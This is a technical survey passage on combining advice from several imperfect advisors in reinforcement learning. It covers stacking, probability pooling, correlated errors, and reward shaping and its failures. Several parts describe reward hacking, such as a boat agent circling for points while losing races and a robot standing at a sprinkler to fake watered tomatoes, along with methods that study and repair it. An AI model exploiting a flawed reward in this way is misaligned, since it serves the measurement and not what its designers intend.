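Statisticians distinguish three situations, which Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017) describe in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*. In the *M-closed* case, the true model is on the list of candidates. In the *M-complete* case, the true model is known but not on the list, and the analyst uses the listed models because they are easier to compute or explain. In the *M-open* case, the true model isn't on the list and nobody can write it down. A pool of advisors is usually M-open, because an agent that already had V\* would have little left to learn.

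In both cases where the truth is off the list, averaging still converges on a single model, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Yao and colleagues recommend *stacking* instead, which searches directly for the mixture that predicts best. It takes two steps:

1. For each observation i, fit every model to all the other observations and record the probability pₖ(yᵢ) that model k gives to the one left out.
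2. Choose nonnegative weights that sum to 1 and maximize Σᵢ ln[w₁p₁(yᵢ) + … + w_N p_N(yᵢ)].

Leaving out an observation prevents a model from receiving a higher weight by memorizing it. Refitting every model without each observation in turn would be slow, so Yao and colleagues fit each model once and approximate the leave-one-out fits by reweighting.

Stacking also avoids a problem with priors. Suppose the data constrain one of a model's parameters to between −1 and 1. Widening that parameter's prior from a scale of 10 to 100 divides the model's posterior probability by about 10. Under averaging, the model would lose most of its weight even though its predictions barely change.

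When advisors have fixed scores, they need no refitting, and stacking maximizes the same likelihood that Bayesian model combination uses. Both settle at 0.75 in the example with A and B, but they differ when the record is short. After one return that favours A, stacking gives A all the weight, while combination with a uniform prior gives it 0.63. Combination therefore suits an agent that has to act on its weights from the first episode better. Leaving observations out matters more when an advisor learns from the agent's own returns, as a value network might if the agent retrains it after every episode.

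Neither rule can do better than the best mixture of its advisors, as the reviewer of Gimelfarb and colleagues pointed out. Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, similarly notes that linear combinations can't reproduce truths that arise in other ways, such as convolutions, which are distributions of sums. For example, one advisor might predict that the agent will collect 3 points from coins, and another that it will collect 4 from gems. If both are right, the return is 7, but every weighted average of their predictions lies between 3 and 4.

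Weights that don't have to sum to 1 would solve this case, since each advisor could have a weight of 1. But such weights wouldn't be probabilities, so the agent would have to fit them another way, and the extra freedom would make it easier to fit noise.

The mixture with the best predictive fit may not give the best average score. Suppose two advisors differ only in cell 2, which they score at 0.8 and 1.1, and every return from that cell is 0.9. Each return is closer to 0.8, so the first advisor gains weight until it has all of it. The agent then scores the cell at 0.8, an error of 0.1. An even split would have given 0.95, with half the error, and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 would have given exactly 0.9.

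This happens because the update is based on a model in which each return comes from one advisor or the other, while the agent uses the weights to average their scores. An older form of stacking, which Yao and colleagues call *stacking of means*, chooses the weights that minimize the squared error of the averaged prediction and would give 2/3 and 1/3. Yao and colleagues prefer the logarithmic version because they want to forecast the whole distribution well. An agent that only needs accurate scores for shaping has good reason to use the older version.

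### Averaging or multiplying probabilities

The weights so far have come from a long record, but the agent also has to decide how to combine what the advisors say about a single question, such as whether an action is the best one. *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) surveys the many proposals for doing this with expert opinions. The usual choice, according to *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011), is the *linear pool*, a weighted average of the probabilities. The review *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments* contrasts this with having the decision maker treat the opinions as data and apply Bayes' rule. If the opinions are independent given the truth, applying Bayes' rule means multiplying odds, as Advise does with labels.

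Suppose two advisors each give an action a probability of 0.7 of being best, and the agent's own probability beforehand was 0.5. The linear pool gives 0.7. Multiplying gives odds of (7/3)², or about 5.4 to 1, a probability of 0.84. With ten such advisors, the linear pool still gives 0.7, while multiplying gives 0.9998.

Which answer is right depends on where the opinions came from. The correct answer is 0.7 if both advisors read the same map, since the second adds no information, but 0.84 if each explored the maze separately, since their agreement is then extra evidence. The linear pool can't take that extra evidence into account, because it can never be more confident than its most confident member. Multiplication can, but if one advisor says 0, the product is 0 whatever the others say.

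Multiplication can also count the starting belief more than once. With four possible actions, both advisors may have begun at 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3, before their own evidence moved them to 0.7. Each advisor's evidence therefore multiplied the odds by 7. The correct combined odds are 1/3 × 7 × 7, or about 16 to 1, which is a probability of 0.94. Multiplying the two final opinions gives 0.84 because it includes the unfavourable starting odds twice.

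The rules also differ when advisors give scores. Inverse-variance weighting amounts to multiplying two normal distributions. In the earlier example, it combined scores of 0.9 and 0.5 into 0.82, and a linear pool with the same weights has the same mean. But the product has a standard deviation of 0.09, while the pool's is 0.20, so an agent that explores more when it is uncertain would explore much more under the linear pool.

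### Errors that advisors share

Multiplication is most dangerous when the agent mistakes copies of one advisor for independent advisors. Three copies of an advisor with C = 0.7 provide no more evidence than one, so the probability should stay at 0.7, but multiplying their labels raises it to 0.93.

Most shared errors are less extreme. Advisors may have learned from the same demonstrations or use the same heuristic in some states. Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper bounds on the group's precision "tend to be remarkably low".

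The simplest case shows why. Suppose n advisors score a state with the same error variance σ², and any two of their errors have correlation ρ. The average of their scores has an error variance of σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n, while n independent advisors would bring it down to σ²/n. The group is therefore worth

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent advisors.

| Correlation ρ | 5 advisors | 50 advisors | No limit on advisors |
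|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 8.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Five advisors whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide as much information as 1.5 independent ones, and adding 45 more barely helps. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) summarizes Clemen and Winkler's answer to how much an extra correlated expert adds as "usually very little". A mediocre advisor whose errors are unrelated to the others' is therefore often a better addition than a sixth similar one.

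When advisors give labels, shared errors can make a majority more credible if one advisor dissents. Suppose five advisors with C = 0.7 all repeat one source on 60% of questions and answer independently on the rest, but the agent can't tell which questions are which. If all five say "right", the agent should believe them with probability 0.73, below the 0.99 that multiplying gives. If they split four to one, they can't have been copying, so the agent can safely multiply and should believe the majority with probability 0.93. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies the general problem of experts whose shared information makes them dependent.

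An agent that estimates ρ by comparing each advisor's score with the observed returns can overestimate it, because every advisor is compared with the same returns and the noise in those returns appears in all of their measured errors. If the returns have a noise variance of 0.06 and two advisors have independent errors, each with a variance of 0.04, the measured correlation is 0.06/0.10, or 0.6, even though the true value of ρ is 0.

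Model combination is less vulnerable to copies than multiplication, because only the copies' total weight affects its predictions. Copies still get an early advantage. If three of four advisors are identical and each starts with one count, their shared opinion starts with 3/4 of the weight. If the designer knows about honest duplication, it is easy to fix by splitting one count among the copies, but deliberate collusion is harder to deal with.

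### A separate learner for each advisor

Opposite opinions can cancel out under any rule that averages scores. The voting learners in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning* avoid this by ranking the actions. With three actions, each learner gives two points to the action it ranks first, one to the second and none to the last. The agent adds up the points and takes the action with the most.

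Rank voting uses only the order of each learner's Q-values, so a learner with huge values has no more influence than the others. An advisor whose scores don't match the scale of the returns also keeps its vote, whereas Bayesian model combination would reduce its weight. But rank voting doesn't estimate reliability, so a bad advisor keeps its full share of the points.

The experiments used mountain car, a standard task in which a car's engine is too weak to climb a hill directly, so the car must first back up the opposite slope. Each step subtracts 1 point from the score. One shaping reward favoured positions further to the right, another height and a third speed. The table shows average scores over whole runs, with and without the speed reward in the pool.

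| Learner | Without speed shaping | With speed shaping |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping | −336.3 | −349.7 |
| Position | −310.4 | −303.4 |
| Height | −283.2 | −292.4 |
| Speed | not used | −158.6 |
| Vote | −211.2 | −168.7 |

Without speed shaping, the vote clearly beat both of its members. Position shaping was the better member in the first fifth of a run (−379 against −594) and the worse one in the last fifth (−290 against −182). The vote scored −331 and −180 in those periods, so it did about as well as whichever shaping was better at the time, without estimating which one that was. With speed shaping in the pool, the vote came close to the best member overall. It was slightly but significantly worse at the end of the run (−162 against −150), because it gave two weaker advisors the same vote as the best one.

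Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues used the same idea in a follow-up, *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles* (2015), to avoid tuning the scale of the shaping rewards. They trained one learner for each of the three shapings at each of five scales (1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000), plus one learner without shaping. The vote of all 16 did as well as a vote of three learners with carefully tuned scales. In a pole-balancing task with two shapings and the same five scales, the full vote eventually did as well as a vote of only the learners that used the better shaping.

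Harutyunyan and colleagues warn that a vote of the whole pool will probably work less well when only a few members help. Voting is also vulnerable to errors that members share. A heuristic included at five scales gets five votes, so the designer implicitly weights each heuristic by choosing how many versions to include. In these experiments each heuristic had the same number of versions, so none got extra votes.

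The learners also had no control over the agent's actions during training. The method guarantees convergence only if the agent's behaviour stays fixed or changes slowly, so the researchers trained the learners on an agent that acted completely at random. The shaping rewards could spread information through the value estimates faster, but they couldn't steer the agent towards useful states, which is normally a large part of their benefit. This makes it hard to compare the results with those of Gimelfarb and colleagues, whose agent followed its advice while it learned.

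### Weights from the advisors' goals

Advisors can also disagree because they want different things. Drivers who demonstrate how to operate a car may care more about speed or more about safety, and a skilled driver whose priorities differ from the learner's can be a worse guide than a clumsy one who shares them. *Bayesian Experience Reuse for Learning from Multiple Demonstrators* (Gimelfarb, Sanner and Lee, 2020) therefore weights demonstrators by how close their goals are to the learner's.

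The method assumes that every reward function is a weighted sum of shared features, which a neural network learns. Demonstrator i's goal is then a vector gᵢ of feature weights, and the agent's own goal is a vector g. The method estimates all of these from rewards in the data, with a mean μ and a total variance v for each. It then looks for weights aᵢ, nonnegative and summing to 1, that make the mixture of goals as close as possible to the agent's. The expected squared distance, apart from a constant, is

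‖μ − Σᵢ aᵢμᵢ‖² + Σᵢ aᵢ²vᵢ

Minimizing this is a *quadratic programme*, a standard type of problem that software solves quickly and exactly. The first term gets smaller as the match improves, and the second gets larger with more reliance on a demonstrator whose goal is uncertain.

Suppose one demonstrator cares only about speed, with mean goal (1, 0), another cares only about safety, with mean goal (0, 1), and the agent's goal is (0.7, 0.3). If both demonstrators' goals are certain, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. If the first one's goal has a variance of 0.5, its weight falls to 0.56. Unlike the model combination update, this rule compares the mixture of the demonstrators' goals with the agent's goal, so it blends the two even when one demonstrator is closer than the other.

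It still treats the demonstrators' errors as independent. If the uncertain demonstrator appears twice in the pool, the penalty on it halves and the two copies together get a weight of 0.62, so the agent trusts that opinion more even though the second copy adds no information.

The agent uses the weights as probabilities for choosing which demonstrator's data to train on, and it gradually replaces the demonstrations with its own experience. In the main test, it ran a supply chain with a factory and six warehouses. The demonstrators had faced different shipping costs. The target task resembled two of the demonstrators' tasks, and the method gave those two roughly equal weights. Gimelfarb and colleagues report that mixing two sources did substantially better than using either alone. However, the results are averages of only five trials, and the paper is inconsistent about which two sources were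 mixed.

This approach needs more information than the others because the demonstrations must include rewards as well as actions, but it can also use bad demonstrations. The record of a failed delivery still includes the penalty for failing, so a demonstrator with poor skills but the right goal can receive a high weight.

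## When agreement with observed returns is a poor measure of reliability

An agent that weights its advisors by how well they predict its returns treats those returns as the truth. This is a mistake if the agent still plays badly, or if its returns are too noisy to tell the advisors apart. The advice can also distort the returns used to judge it, and sometimes the reward from the environment is wrong.

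### Returns from an unskilled agent

Suppose the best achievable return from a state is 10, but a beginner agent collects only 2. Its returns so far have a standard deviation of 4. Under the Gaussian evidence model of Bayesian model combination, an advisor that correctly scored the state at 10 gets evidence of 0.14, while an advisor that scored it at 3 gets 0.97. A score equal to the observed return would get 1. If the two advisors started with one count each, this single return cuts the accurate advisor's weight from 0.50 to 0.37.

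No policy can average more than V\*, so the agent's lack of skill always lowers returns and favours the pessimist. The evidence shifts towards the accurate advisor only when the agent's average return exceeds the midpoint between the two advisors' scores, which is 6.5 here. If the agent multiplies the evidence over its whole record, then after 50 early returns of 2 it needs about 64 returns of 10 before it rates the two advisors equally.

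The agent could ignore its early returns and start judging advisors once its returns stop rising, but by then advice is of little use. REPaIR instead uses the highest return seen so far. In a deterministic task, this can't exceed V\*, and it approaches V\* as the agent improves. In a noisy task, lucky returns can push it above V\*. If a skilled agent's returns average 10 with a standard deviation of 4, the highest of 100 will be about 20.

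Another option is to check whether an advisor ranks the states correctly. In the column, an agent that flips a coin in every cell can expect returns of 0.17, 0.38 and 0.67 from cells 1, 2 and 3. These are far below the true values but in the same order. This check fails when a lack of skill changes the order. For example, a narrow bridge may be the best route for an expert but the worst for a beginner who keeps falling off.

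### How many returns it takes to separate two advisors

Even a skilled agent's returns vary. Suppose one advisor's score is exactly right and another's is off by D. If the returns have standard deviation σ, each one adds D²/(2σ²) on average to the log-odds in favour of the right advisor. Odds of 20 to 1 correspond to log-odds of about 3, so the agent needs about

6σ²/D²

independent returns. With σ = 4 and D = 1, that is 96.

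This figure is only an average. After 96 returns, the wrong advisor still has about an 11% chance of being ahead. An agent that wants a 95% chance of reaching 20 to 1 needs about 3.5 times as many returns.

| Difference D, with σ = 4 | Returns for 20 to 1 on average | Returns for a 95% chance of 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 383 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 96 | 340 |
| 2 | 24 | 84 |
| 4 | 6 | 21 |

The returns within one episode overlap, so a cautious agent would count only one per episode as evidence. Gimelfarb and colleagues' grid-world agent took no more than 100 episodes to give most of the weight to V\* rather than to a heuristic that they describe as quantitatively very similar. Counting the return from every step as separate evidence probably helped it do this.

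An agent can learn more from each return by measuring the noise within each state, because the pooled variance in the evidence formula also includes real differences between states. Suppose returns from any one state have a standard deviation of 1, while the states' values have a standard deviation of 4. The pooled variance is then 17, and an agent that uses it needs about 102 returns to tell apart advisors who differ by 1. An agent that measured the noise within each state would need 6, but it would have to visit each state several times, which is unrealistic in a large task.

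The agent can also look for states where its advisors disagree strongly, because one return where they differ by 4 is as informative as 16 returns where they differ by 1. If they nearly agree everywhere, it rarely matters which one the agent trusts, unless the small difference changes which action it chooses.

More returns don't correct for a lack of skill, though. A thousand returns from a beginner only make the agent more certain that the pessimist is right.

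### Advice that shapes its own test

Suppose the agent can go left for a return of 5 or right for a return of 10. Advisor A predicts a return of 5 for left and 0 for right, while advisor B predicts 4 and 10. An agent that starts out trusting A goes left, collects 5 and finds that A was exactly right and B was off by 1. With σ = 1, ten such trips favour A by about 148 to 1. The agent never discovers that A is wrong about the right-hand route, because it follows A's advice and always goes left.

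*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a similar problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where the agent can learn a state's reward only by being in that state. The paper calls such states "self-observing". The estimators of C have a version of this problem because they evaluate labels using a policy that the agent learned partly by following those labels.

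An experiment in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) shows how this can stall learning. A simulated robot had to water all the tomatoes in a grid, but it also received reward for standing at a sprinkler that made the tomatoes look watered. One method tried to correct the reward function by comparing pairs of the robot's own trajectories. The robot always headed for the sprinkler and passed up to three tomatoes on the way. The comparisons favored trajectories that passed more tomatoes, so the method raised the reward in that area. The robot kept returning there and never explored the top half of the grid.

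In the example with A and B, one trip to the right would be enough to expose A. An agent could therefore act without advice in some episodes and judge its advisors only on those. But it will play worse in these episodes, which brings back the bias against accurate advisors. Starting episodes in random states avoids some of this, but usually requires a simulator.

### Rewards that leak into the returns

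Because the agent learns from the composite reward, a programmer can easily make the mistake of computing the returns from it too. The pseudocode of Gimelfarb and colleagues does not rule this out. It passes the sum of the task's own reward and the shaping reward to a training procedure and gets the returns back, but it does not specify whether they include the shaping reward.

If an episode starts in state s and ends in a state with a score of 0, its discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ̂(s), where Φ̂(s) is the agent's own combined score for s. Because of this leak, the composite return equals the true return minus Φ̂(s).

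Suppose the pool contains a perfect advisor with weight w and a constant-zero advisor with weight 1 − w. Then Φ̂ = wV\*, and an agent that plays perfectly observes a composite return of (1 − w)V\*. The perfect advisor appears to be off by wV\*, and the constant-zero advisor by (1 − w)V\*. The perfect advisor therefore loses weight whenever w is above one half, and the agent ends up trusting it no more than the constant-zero advisor.

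The leak is more dangerous if advisors can add any reward they like. Suppose an advisor gives the agent a reward of 1 per step in a task that never ends, with γ = 0.95, and predicts a return of 20. If the agent's own reward is always 0, the composite return is also 20, and the advisor looks perfect because the reward it added produced the return it predicted.

When the agent uses observed returns, it can record its own reward before adding anything to it. Returns built from Q-values are harder to correct because the Q-values are learned from composite rewards. With a fixed Φ̂, the agent can add Φ̂(s) back to its learned Q-values, but Φ̂ changes after every episode, so this correction is only approximate. Training a second set of Q-values on the agent's own reward alone would solve the problem, but it would require a second learner.

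### When the own reward is wrong

Everitt and colleagues describe a boat-racing game in which an agent scored points by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, while losing every race. Suppose the loop returns 10 game points but is worth nothing to the designers, and one advisor scores it at 0. With σ = 4, each return favours a rival who scored the loop at 10 by 23 to 1. The agent soon stops listening to the only advisor who objected to the flaw. More returns don't help, and neither does more skill, because a better player exploits the flaw more effectively.

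In the model of Everitt and colleagues, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward, and a corruption function determines how it differs from the true one. The agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than an agent that knew which world it was in would get.

Their impossibility result is that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world, where each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it acts the same way in both, and if it averages a true reward of 0.8 in one, it must average 0.2 in the other.

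Limiting the corruption does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent knows that only a few states are corrupt, that it can reach any state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds like this in which a Bayesian agent still has an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that could be corrupt. With n = 100, the regret is 0.99 out of a possible 1, even though only two states are corrupt. After exploring, the agent settles on a favourite state. In another world that looks identical to the agent, that state is nearly worthless and the best state looks poor.

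This is a worst-case result and doesn't show that such agents usually fail. But the agent in the proof uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward, just as an agent does when it uses returns to judge its advisors. Treating reward as evidence therefore doesn't protect an agent that can't check that evidence.

### Information from outside the corrupt state

The agent can avoid this result if it can learn about a state's reward while it is in a different state, which Everitt and colleagues call *decoupled feedback*. Suppose at most q states give corrupt observations. The agent can still learn a state's true reward if it can observe that reward from one state that is certain to be safe, or from more than 2q different states (five are enough when q = 2). With more than 2q states, the majority of observations must be right, because at most q are wrong. If one of these conditions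 holds for every state, the agent's average regret falls to zero over time.

Ordinary reinforcement learning can meet this condition only if nothing is corrupt. A supervisor who evaluates situations back in the laboratory can meet it, and so can stories that describe a state from many other places. An advisor's objection to the boat's loop could also be this kind of information, as long as whatever corrupts the reward doesn't also corrupt the advice.

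The theorem is about faulty sensors, though. It assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it receives the information, and it is stated in terms of the number of places, not the number of advisors. An evaluator who is wrong about the loop will be wrong wherever the agent asks. Everitt and colleagues say that such cases probably need different assumptions. The proof's bound on the number of steps is also very large, about 8 × 10¹⁶ for an open 5×5 grid with five actions, although an agent that explored sensibly would need far fewer.

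An agent without outside information can still limit the damage by optimizing less hard. With *quantilization*, it chooses at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of always going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, the average regret is at most about 0.06.

Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid with one corrupt tile, which had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. The last column gives results for the best of the three thresholds they tried, so it slightly overstates the method's performance.

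| Goal tiles | Q-learning, observed reward | Q-learning, true reward | Quantilizing agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.77 |

The quantilizing agent's results varied a lot between runs because it sometimes picked the corrupt tile and stayed there. It does better with more goal tiles because a random choice is then more likely to land on one.

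### Repairing the reward with preferences

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use outside information to correct the reward itself. In their method, *preference-based reward repair*, a person supplies an approximate reward function, and the agent learns a correction g that it adds to the reward for each transition. Each round has three steps:

1. Train a policy on the current corrected reward.
2. Collect k trajectories from this policy and k from a fixed *reference policy*, such as an older controller, and ask which trajectory is better in each of the k² pairs.
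3. Update g to fit all the answers so far.

The update also has two penalties that keep g small. If the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, they push g towards zero on both trajectories. If it ranked the pair wrongly, they push g towards zero on the better one, so most of the correction comes from lowering the reward of the worse one. This works well when the original reward is too high for some behaviour, as in the boat race. The penalties also keep the agent exploring. Without them, the robot in the tomato grid learned to overvalue the three tomatoes that the reference policy visited and ignored others.

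| Task | Flaw in the original reward | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic lockdowns | Ignores the political cost of restrictions | 6,241 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment before health | 1,521 |
| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed, so cars block the on-ramp | 361 |
| Tomato grid | Pays for tomatoes that only look watered | 361 |

After two updates, the method beat every rival in all tasks except traffic, where it tied with a method that learned a reward from preferences alone. By the end, it matched or beat every rival in every task and outperformed the reference policy. These results are averages of only three runs, and a program that knew the true reward made all comparisons. Two updates in the pandemic task take 12,482 comparisons, which would be a lot of work for a person.

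Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the reference policy. The proof assumes unlimited data and error-free preferences based on how far each trajectory falls short of optimal play. The experiments used noisy preferences based on total reward, so the theorem doesn't cover them. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the agent will find the best policy. The researchers give a small example in which the agent finds an option better than the reference policy's. After that, every comparison agrees with the corrected reward, so g stops changing, even though a still better option exists.

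The method allows for random errors in the preferences but not for bias. If a person consistently preferred the wrong behaviour, the learned reward would favour that behaviour, and the method would not detect the error.

### Learning from corrected actions

*Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that both the reward and the advisor can be wrong. The advisor watches a short stretch of play and may replace one action with a better one. In the experiments, the advisor corrected at most 1% of the agent's steps.

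The agent first adjusts its Q-values to raise each corrected action above the alternatives by a fixed margin, and stops once its choices match a preset share of the corrections. It then continues with ordinary Q-learning on the reward while still training toward that margin, which spreads the effect of the corrections to other states. In states without a correction, an earlier copy of the agent's network supplies the preferred action, which makes learning more stable.

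The table shows results for seven Atari games with the larger budget of corrections. The advisor was a previously trained agent. The column for corrections alone gives the better of two methods.

| Game | Advisor | Reward alone | Corrections alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 20,030 |
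| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 3,188 |

Using both signals was better than using either alone in six games and tied in Alien. But these games are a weak test of learning with a wrong reward, because the advisor had learned from the same reward as the agent, the sign of each change in the game score. The corrections therefore passed on the results of the advisor's longer training more than they fixed a flaw in the reward.

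A driving task came closer to the problem. In one version, the only reward was a penalty for crashing, and people supplied 500 corrections. The car learned to overtake at high speed, which the researchers could never get it to do with that reward alone. It crashed in 22% of episodes, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections.

Jiang and colleagues also replaced some of the simulated advisor's corrections with random actions. Performance held up well when fewer than 25% were random. At 50%, the agent could still do significantly better than the advisor it learned from.

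The method tolerates bad advice without measuring how bad it is. It gives the reward and the corrections equal weight by default. The researchers suggest changing this if one source is likely to be worse, but the agent has no way to find out which one that is. They think the combination works because the two signals usually go wrong in different states, so each can correct the other. They leave it to future work to establish when this is true. It would not be true if the advisor also mistook circling in the lagoon for good racing.

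## Reliability that differs between states or changes over time

Jiang and colleagues' explanation assumes that an advisor is better in some states than in others. A single C or weight for each advisor can't represent this difference.

Suppose two advisors answer yes-or-no questions about moves in a 6×6 grid. Advisor A is right 90% of the time in the western half and 50% in the eastern half, and advisor B is the reverse. Both have an overall C of 0.7, so an agent that keeps a single reliability estimate for each advisor weights them equally, has to guess whenever they disagree, and is right 70% of the time. An agent that followed A in the west and B in the east would be right 90% of the time.

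A single reliability number can also make a useful advisor look worthless. An advisor who is right on 90% of labels in one half and 10% in the other has an overall C of 0.5 and a log-odds weight of zero, even though all its labels are informative.

### What it costs to split the record

One remedy is to estimate reliability separately for each cell, but each estimate then rests on fewer labels. Suppose the agent checks the same number of labels in each cell and estimates reliability as the fraction that were correct. For advisor A, the agent needs about 4 checked labels per cell, or 150 in total, before 36 separate estimates have a smaller average squared error than one overall estimate. If A's reliabilities were 0.75 and 0.65 instead, the agent would need about 81 per cell, or 2,900 in total.

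An agent that knew in advance to split the grid into two halves would need only about 4 labels in total in the first case and 83 in the second. How the agent groups states therefore matters as much as whether it groups them. The four methods below differ mainly in how they group states and in what evidence they use to judge whether advice was good.

### REPaIR: trust in a label on one action

*Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) estimates trust separately for each state and action. One of its examples is a teacher who doesn't understand a robot arm's joint limits, and so gives bad feedback near them and good feedback elsewhere. The paper's algorithm, REPaIR, filters the labels before they reach a learner such as Advise.

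For each labelled action, REPaIR stores R_max, the highest total reward of any episode in which the agent took that action in that state and received that label. It then rescales this figure to lie between 0 and 1:

t = (R_max − lowest R_max) / (highest R_max − lowest R_max)

Trust is t for a "right" label and 1 − t for a "wrong" one. REPaIR keeps the label if trust reaches an upper threshold, reverses it if trust is at or below a lower threshold, and discards it otherwise.

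In the main simulation, the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, then end the task. It earned 100 points for ending correctly, lost 10 for ending wrongly, and lost 1 for every other action, so a perfect episode earned 94. Suppose the stored figures run from −106 to 94 and the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.85. If the best episode with a given action earned 84, then t = 0.95, and REPaIR keeps a "right" label on that action but reverses a "wrong" one. If the best episode earned −6, then t = 0.5, and REPaIR discards either label.

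The formula has a weakness in tasks where mistakes are easy to undo, because each action gets credit for the whole episode. An agent that puts a fifth object in the first bin and takes it out again can still earn 92. Labeling the placement "wrong" is correct, but the label's trust is only 0.01, so REPaIR reverses the label.

Kessler Faulkner and colleagues added REPaIR to Advise and to versions of control sharing and action biasing that also learn to predict feedback. They gave correct labels in a randomly chosen share of states and incorrect labels in the rest. Each learner has a setting for how much it trusts labels. They kept this at 0.8 for the learners with REPaIR and tried ten values for those without it. The table gives the number of these values against which adding REPaIR was significantly better, followed by the number against which it was significantly worse.

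| States with correct labels | Control sharing | Action biasing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 20% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 1 | 6 / 0 |
| 40% | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 60% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 4 | 5 / 3 |
| 80% | 0 / 4 | 3 / 3 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 3 / 5 | 1 / 6 | 6 / 3 |

The researchers report that REPaIR matched or improved performance in 83% of cases for control sharing, 83% for action biasing and 100% for Advise. Each case is one of the six rows, and it counts as a success if REPaIR did at least as well as the learner did with most of the ten values. This measure is generous, since control sharing at 60% counts as a success even though REPaIR was never significantly better there and was worse than four of the ten values.

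REPaIR helped most when no more than 40% of states had correct labels, but at those levels the researchers report no advantage over a learner that received no labels. They report an advantage over that learner once at least 60% of states had correct labels when using action biasing or Advise, and at least 80% when using control sharing. The best results came from learners whose trust setting happened to match the true quality of the labels, so REPaIR is mostly useful as a safeguard when that quality is unknown.

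Another experiment used REPaIR on a robot arm that had to find and grasp a cup on a 4×4 grid. A camera system labelled each move by whether it brought the gripper closer to the cup, but in a quarter of the states the gripper completely hid the cup from the camera. Over five runs, Advise with REPaIR scored 1,788, compared with 1,680 for Advise at C = 0.8 and 1,027 at C = 0.2. These differences weren't significant (p = 0.44), so the experiment mainly shows that the method runs on a real robot.

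Kessler Faulkner and colleagues point out that REPaIR also needs the agent's own reward to be correct. In the boat race, the loop in the lagoon would earn one of the highest total rewards, so REPaIR would change an advisor's label for it from "wrong" to "right".

### LUNAA: three signs of doubtful advice

Scherf, Turan and Koert (2022), in *Learning from Unreliable Human Action Advice in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, adapted REPaIR's idea to advice that recommends an action. Their algorithm, LUNAA, combines three indicators, each between 0 and 1:

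- *Consistency* looks at the last ten recommendations in the state. It is 1 if the person always recommended this action, 0.6 for eight times out of ten, and 0 for half the time or less.
- *Retrospective optimality* is REPaIR's t, applied to the recommended action.
- *Behavioural cues* are signs that the person was unsure, such as a slow response or facial movements.

Trust equals the lowest of the three indicators, so one low indicator is enough to reduce it. The agent rejects a recommendation with probability 1 − trust or with a probability that rises over the episodes, whichever is higher. The rising probability limits the damage from bad advice that none of the indicators detects.

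In a simulated grid with one badly advised state, an agent using the first two indicators, consistency and retrospective optimality, learned faster than an agent without advice and one whose trust simply fell over time when the wrong advice varied. When the advisor always gave the same wrong recommendation, the agent using the indicators did no better than the one with falling trust, and both learned more slowly than an agent without advice. Consistency can't reveal an error that the advisor always repeats, and retrospective optimality works only after the agent has found a better action than the one recommended.

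Adding simulated behavioural cues solved this problem, and the agent then learned faster than all the others. But the simulated advisor looked unsure almost every time it was wrong. When it looked certain half the times it was wrong, the agent again learned more slowly than without advice.

An experiment with 28 people suggests that this is a serious limitation. They helped a robot sort orange and blue objects into boxes of the same colours, but the correct box depended on weight, which they couldn't see. As intended, they gave good advice about approaching and grasping objects and often bad advice about boxes. The first two indicators were enough to speed up learning from recordings of this advice. But when people got no feedback, they chose boxes slightly faster than they gave other advice (a median of 1.60 seconds against 1.81). They were wrong without being unsure, so using response time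 as a cue would have made the agent trust their advice about boxes more.

Response time worked better in a second task, where people knew that weight mattered and had to judge unfamiliar objects. They took a median of 2.56 seconds to choose a box for these objects, compared with 1.27 seconds to give advice that wasn't about sorting. Facial movements didn't clearly separate certain from uncertain advice. The cues therefore indicate doubt, and help against errors only when people are unsure of the advice they get wrong.

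### Weights learned from their effect on the agent

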